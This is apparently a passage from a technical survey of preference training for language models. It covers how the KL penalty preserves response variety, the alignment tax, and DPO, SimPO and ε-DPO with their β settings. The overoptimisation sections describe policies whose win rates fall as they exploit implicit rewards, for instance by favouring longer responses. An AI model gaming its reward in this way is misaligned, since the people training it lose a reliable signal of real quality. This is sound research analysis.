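The first expectation is the cross-entropy, which penalises responses that are improbable under the reference policy. On its own, it would be lowest for a policy that always gave the reference's most probable response. The second is the policy's entropy, which is high when its responses are varied. Entropy is subtracted, so variety lowers the penalty. The two terms cancel when the policy matches the reference, whose responses may or may not be varied.

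Some narrowing may also happen before RLHF starts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole responses. A penalty measured from the SFT model cannot restore variety that supervised training removed.

### What a stronger penalty preserves

Experiments that vary β generally support a trade-off between reward and variety. *SuperHF* (2023) tests an alternative to PPO based on repeated supervised training. Without a KL penalty, the model received the highest rewards, but its responses were very similar to one another. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, it received slightly less reward, but its responses were almost as varied as those of the LLaMA model it started from. Starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of coefficients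 that gave both high reward and high variety.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased variety but lowered the reward model's score, though people might not have noticed any loss of quality. Raising the sampling temperature during training affected variety less than raising β did. The paper's own method gave more varied responses than ordinary RLHF at the same β without lowering the score, so a stronger penalty isn't the only way to get variety.

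A method that rewards entropy directly may do better still. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) trains the policy to maximise its entropy subject to a constraint on quality instead of distance. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, RLHF reduced variety in most settings, while this method beat RLHF on both variety and quality in every setting. A version that kept a KL term matched or beat RLHF on quality with Qwen models, but did slightly worse with Llama models. The method needs the quality constraint because rewarding randomness can produce gibberish, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they gave a bonus for it.

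### When the starting model is weak

Wang, Shen and colleagues explain theoretically how a model's answers lose variety without a KL penalty, even when many answers are equally correct (*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, 2025). They treat planning as finding a path through a network of points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

Once a model has learned to choose only valid next steps, further training can still shift probability among them. Suppose each step's probability comes from its own adjustable number, as in Razin and colleagues' simplified policy. With a step size of 1, sampling step k raises its number by one and lowers each step's number by that step's current probability. Steps are sampled in proportion to their probabilities, so the average change is zero, but individual changes are random and reinforce themselves.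 If two steps start at 50% each, sampling the first once raises it to 73%, which makes it more likely to be sampled again.

Wang and colleagues measure narrowness as the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the valid steps to the policy. This divergence is a convex function of the policy's parameters, so random changes that average zero cannot lower its expected value and may raise it. The policy therefore drifts towards a single path, although the reward did not favour any one.

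The drift depends on the algorithm. The theorem covers plain policy gradients, which reinforce every correct answer. With GRPO, this particular drift would stop once every sampled answer is correct, because GRPO then makes no update.

With a KL penalty, the stable policy follows the familiar formula, where the reward is the probability that a step leads to a valid path. Suppose one step always succeeds and the other always fails. The next table gives the stable probability of the right step for two starting models.

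| Starting probability of the right step | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.5, the KL penalty keeps the weak model close to its original mistakes, while the capable model is right most of the time. Wang and colleagues use this difference to explain why studies disagree about the penalty. Staying close to the starting model preserves useful variety if that model is already capable, but hinders learning if it isn't.

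The experiments fit the theory. A one-layer transformer trained without a penalty reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but eventually produced only one distinct path for each pair of points across 100 attempts. As its paths became less varied, further training made it less accurate on new problems. With a penalty, it kept finding many paths but made more mistakes on the training problems. The reward was always correct, so this benefit of the penalty is separate from protection against reward model errors. It is not yet known whether the benefit is as large in a full-sized language model with a learned reward.

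### Abilities outside the reward

RLHF can also make a model worse at tasks that the preference data doesn't cover, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied this loss in OpenLLaMA-3B. In each round of its main method, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained on the responses with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined.

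The team compared several remedies, including early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on changes to the weights. All of them preserved abilities at the cost of some reward. The best trade-off usually came from model averaging, which blends the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Because the blending happens after training, a developer can test many values of α from a single run, whereas each value of β needs a separate run.

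For PPO, Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging against KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and retained abilities. As in the InstructGPT study, the KL penalty did little for tasks outside the training prompts, whereas averaging moves the model's weights back toward their earlier values, which affects its behaviour on every kind of text.

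Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, as InstructGPT did, is another way to preserve abilities that the prompts don't cover. Lin and colleagues tried this with up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. It beat model averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation, perhaps because even that much text was a tiny sample of the original 1.2 trillion tokens.

Averaging doesn't always lower the reward. When the team blended only the lowest layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They suggest that these layers hold basic features that all the tasks share, such as representations of words. They then gave three groups of layers separate blending ratios and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6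 to 37.2. The gains are small, but they came without a trade-off between these measures.

The alignment tax varies between studies. In the ODIN experiments, policies trained with either reward model stayed within a point of the SFT model on tests of general knowledge, reading and difficult reasoning. Their responses were only slightly longer than the SFT model's, so the policies may not have changed enough to lose much ability.

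Lin and colleagues found that the KL penalty also helps prevent PPO training from collapsing. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.3 to β = 0.05 raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and began refusing questions or leaving sentences unfinished. This pattern held across more than 20 runs. A win rate would reveal a collapse afterwards, but a comparison of only the successful policies doesn't show how many runs failed. The network PPO uses to predict rewards may be partly responsible, since its errors grew sharply before or during each collapse.

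Preserving variety is the best supported of the KL penalty's benefits that a win rate can miss. Changing β alone changed variety in several experiments, and the theory predicts this effect when the starting model is capable. But the evidence comes from fairly small models and automatic measures, and it doesn't show how much variety users want. The case for using the KL penalty to retain abilities is weaker, because averaging the weights retained them better.

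## Preference training without a separate reward model or a reference model

The experiments so far changed the reward model or the KL penalty within one pipeline, whereas some newer methods remove parts of it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) has no reference model either. Both bring large gains in win rate. However, DPO still learns a reward, and SimPO still relies on other limits on how far the policy moves, so these gains don't show that RLHF can do without a reward or such limits.

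### From the optimal policy to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the closed-form optimum, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. What remains is β times the amount by which the policy has shifted the log-odds between the two responses:

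$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward model loss with each response's score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), which serves as the response's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any Bradley–Terry reward up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect preferences between responses. DPO thus learns a reward through the policy itself, without a separate reward network or the additional training stage.

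The first experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL distance. It also beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier. Because that version had the true reward and the same kind of KL limit, its lower reward must have come from how PPO searched for the optimum.

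In a small human study, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time. But they preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so this PPO policy was little better than the SFT model it started from, and a weak baseline. Ivison and colleagues used a more thorough set-up and found that PPO did slightly better than DPO.

### One coefficient with two effects

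In the two-stage pipeline, a developer fits the reward model first and can then try several values of β with it. A developer can't do this with DPO, because β also converts the policy's probabilities into rewards. Suppose a policy has shifted the log-odds of a pair by h = 10. At β = 0.1 the implied reward difference is 1, so the policy predicts that labellers will choose the preferred response 73% of the time. At β = 0.01 the same policy predicts 52%. If labellers choose it 73% of the time, training at β = 0.01 will push the shift in log-odds towards 100.

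The gradient for one pair shows both effects:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Lowering β shrinks the first factor, which scales the whole update. It also keeps the second factor close to ½ for longer, so the preference pair keeps pushing the policy away from the reference. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, DPO would reach the same policy as the two-stage pipeline with the same β. In a real run, changing β affects both the pull towards the reference and the implicit reward learned by the time training stops. A sweep over β therefore can't show which of the two caused an improvement.

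### What fixed data leave open

DPO's loss includes the reference policy but does not directly control the KL distance from it. That distance is an average over the policy's own responses, which DPO never samples. The loss depends only on the log-odds within each pair of responses in the dataset.

In the three-response example, suppose the data compare A with B many times but never include C. Labellers prefer B 73% of the time because its true reward is one point higher. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that gives B about 1.16 times as often as A. Here are two such policies:

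| P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | DPO loss | KL distance (nats) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.462 | 0.537 | 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.900 | 0.58 | 5.9 | −3.55 |

A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses would distinguish the two solutions, but the DPO loss can't. Training doesn't pick between them at random, because a language model shares its weights across responses, but the loss doesn't rule out the second.

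*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result and tests it with a small recurrent network on an artificial task. After supervised training on three sequences, the network was trained on a single comparison, using DPO or one of two related losses. With each loss, it moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the data, though the DPO results varied considerably between runs.

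When each pair has only one label, as in a typical dataset, −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β. The two other losses address this weakness. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (βh − 1)², which is lowest at h = 1/β. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − βh), which falls to zero at h = 1/β and stays there as h grows. Both still use only the dataset's responses.

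Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during the training that leads to it. They also describe a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on fixed data and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. The chi-squared version of DPO instead puts a stricter penalty in the loss itself.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

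Rafailov and colleagues also measured how quality changes with distance from the reference model under DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, after one pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints.

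With all three methods, win rates rose with KL distance and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL distance kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further than the larger ones at the same β, and declined almost immediately. With IPO, the policy generally moved less than with the other losses, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation.

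With the win rate in place of the gold reward, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in the square root of KL distance fitted about equally well, so the results are not evidence for their formula over this quadratic. Each win rate was also measured on only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points.

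The curves look like Gao and colleagues', but they mean something different. Gao and colleagues optimised a policy further and further against one fixed reward model. Here every value of β and every checkpoint has its own implicit reward, so a falling win rate could come from a worse reward or from stronger optimisation of the same one. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show which, because it had no clear relation to the win rate among models of the same size.

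Longer summaries were an obvious possible cause of overoptimisation. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the researchers added a length correction to the loss, which shifted the frontier between win rate and KL distance. Overoptimisation remained and may have become worse. The corrected policies had higher win rates after adjusting for length, but fell behind the standard ones over part of the KL range.

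Response length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models than for larger ones, and more under small KL budgets than under large ones. The researchers hypothesise that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest pattern in the data. If so, tightening the KL limit could make a policy depend more on length, even though it would limit other damage.

### Removing the reference model

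*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) proves that deleting π_ref from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a reference that gives every possible text the same probability. The KL divergence from such a reference is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty rewards randomness. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they rewarded randomness, so a method without a reference needs some other way to restrain the policy.

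Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its reward, and require the preferred response to win by a margin γ:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and β only scales the reward, because there is no KL term for it to multiply. With the settings for one of the paper's Mistral models, β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the preferred response reaches the margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.8 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes its tokens typically about 2.2 times as probable.

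The SimPO paper compares SimPO with DPO on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in two versions. The researchers did the supervised fine-tuning themselves for the "base" version and started from a public instruction-tuned model for the "instruct" version. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, statistically corrected for response length.

| Training | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
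|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% | – | – |
| SimPO, no length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% | – | – |

SimPO beat DPO by about four to six points in every column. Removing the reference does not explain this gain, because without length normalisation (last row) SimPO did worse than DPO and wrote long, repetitive text. Longer responses have lower total probabilities under any model, and dividing by the reference's probability cancels part of this effect. The reference model in DPO therefore also acts as a rough length correction, and SimPO's normalisation corrects for length better.

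Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's stability to a small learning rate, varied preference data, and language models' tendency to keep what they already know. They also trained for only one pass over the data. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small, but they measured it on the dataset's preferred responses, which shows little about how far the policy's own output had moved. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

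SimPO needs careful tuning. The best margin, γ, ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four settings, and the best learning rate varied threefold. As the margin increased, the model kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs, but its win rate rose and then fell. The search covered twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO, so some of SimPO's lead may come from the larger search.

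GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons, but there is also some evidence from human judges. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, after training with SimPO. Maths scores fell in some cases. The Mistral instruct model's score on GSM8K fell from 40.5% to 35.3% with SimPO, but only to 40.3% with DPO.

### Changing the strength or identity of the reference

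Liu and colleagues kept the reference model and varied β in DPO, using 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Tülu 2 models. The first two columns of results show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The other columns, which cover only Mistral, show how often the implicit reward and the policy's probability ranked the preferred response first in held-out pairs.

| β | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Tülu 2 | Implicit reward correct | Policy probability correct |
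|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.6% | 8.5% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier projects, but the next smaller value tested was harmful. At β = 0.005, the Tülu model stopped producing usable text. Lowering β also moved the probabilities of a small group of tokens far from the reference model's, which the researchers think makes the model unstable.

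The last two columns show how much of the policy's ranking comes from the reference. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward was right on 72% of pairs, but the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability only half the time. The formula predicts this gap when the reference strongly favours the rejected response, often because that response is shorter. The implicit reward improved little as β fell, so the policy's ranking changed mostly because the reference had less influence.

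With β tuned in this way, DPO outperformed ORPO, a reference-free method that had reportedly beaten it. Poor tuning of β is less likely to explain SimPO's reported advantage over DPO, because Meng and colleagues had included β = 0.01 in their search for DPO.

Liu and colleagues also tried two more capable models as the reference in place of the SFT model. This improved the result only when the reference was compatible with the model being trained, and that compatibility probably came from a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Unlike a KL penalty towards the starting model, a penalty towards a better model could improve the policy by itself, because it pulls the policy towards the better model's answers.

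### A different β for each comparison

A single β treats every comparison alike. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair during training. It estimates how the policy's log-odds for the preferred response would change if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower value. If they rise as β grows, it gets the higher one, and otherwise β stays the same. The batch average becomes the β for the next step.

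The estimate needs no additional training runs, because the closed form links the optimal policies for different coefficients. If π is the optimum at β, the optimum at β/λ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi(y \mid x)^{\lambda}.$$

The method approximates this by blending the two models' outputs at each token, and DPO already computes these outputs. During training, the method uses the current policy in place of the optimal one, so the estimate is rough at first.

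On the Llama 3 instruct model, ε-DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.4%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. With Mistral, ε-DPO also had the highest length-corrected win rate, but SimPO did better on the uncorrected win rate and on a second benchmark. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods.

A separate dialogue experiment measured win rate and KL distance for four starting values of β. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy. TR-DPO periodically updates the reference, much as Ackermann and colleagues' resets do. It moved the policy further, and its win rate was lower than ε-DPO's at the same KL distance.

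These gains don't show that the KL penalty itself should vary between examples. A higher β also increases a pair's weight in the gradient, and Lee and colleagues found that their method tends to raise β for pairs that the model is unsure how to rank. An earlier method, β-DPO, does roughly the opposite. It sets β for each batch and raises it when the implicit reward gap is large. It also beat DPO on the Llama model with 43.4%. If nearly opposite rules both help, the benefit may come from reweighting the data or from a better average β.

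### The reward in the preference data

In all these methods, the preference labels determine the direction in which the policy changes. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every pair would train the policy towards the responses people rejected, even with the same algorithm, β and reference model.

In some cases, a separate reward model is still used at an earlier stage, to choose the preference pairs. For the instruct models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model and used a public reward model, PairRM, to pick the best and worst as a pair. Replacing PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, improved the results significantly, and the Gemma model that rose on Chatbot Arena was trained on pairs selected with ArmoRM. The base models were trained on pairs that GPT-4 had scored. SimPO's results are therefore partly evidence that a good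 reward model helps, even though SimPO's loss doesn't include one.

DPO and SimPO show that a policy can learn from a given set of preferences without a second network or reinforcement learning, but they cannot score responses the policy begins to write later in training. Raheja and Pochhi describe iterative versions of DPO that address this by collecting new preferences on the current policy's output. If a reward model supplies those preferences, the procedure again contains most of the original RLHF pipeline.
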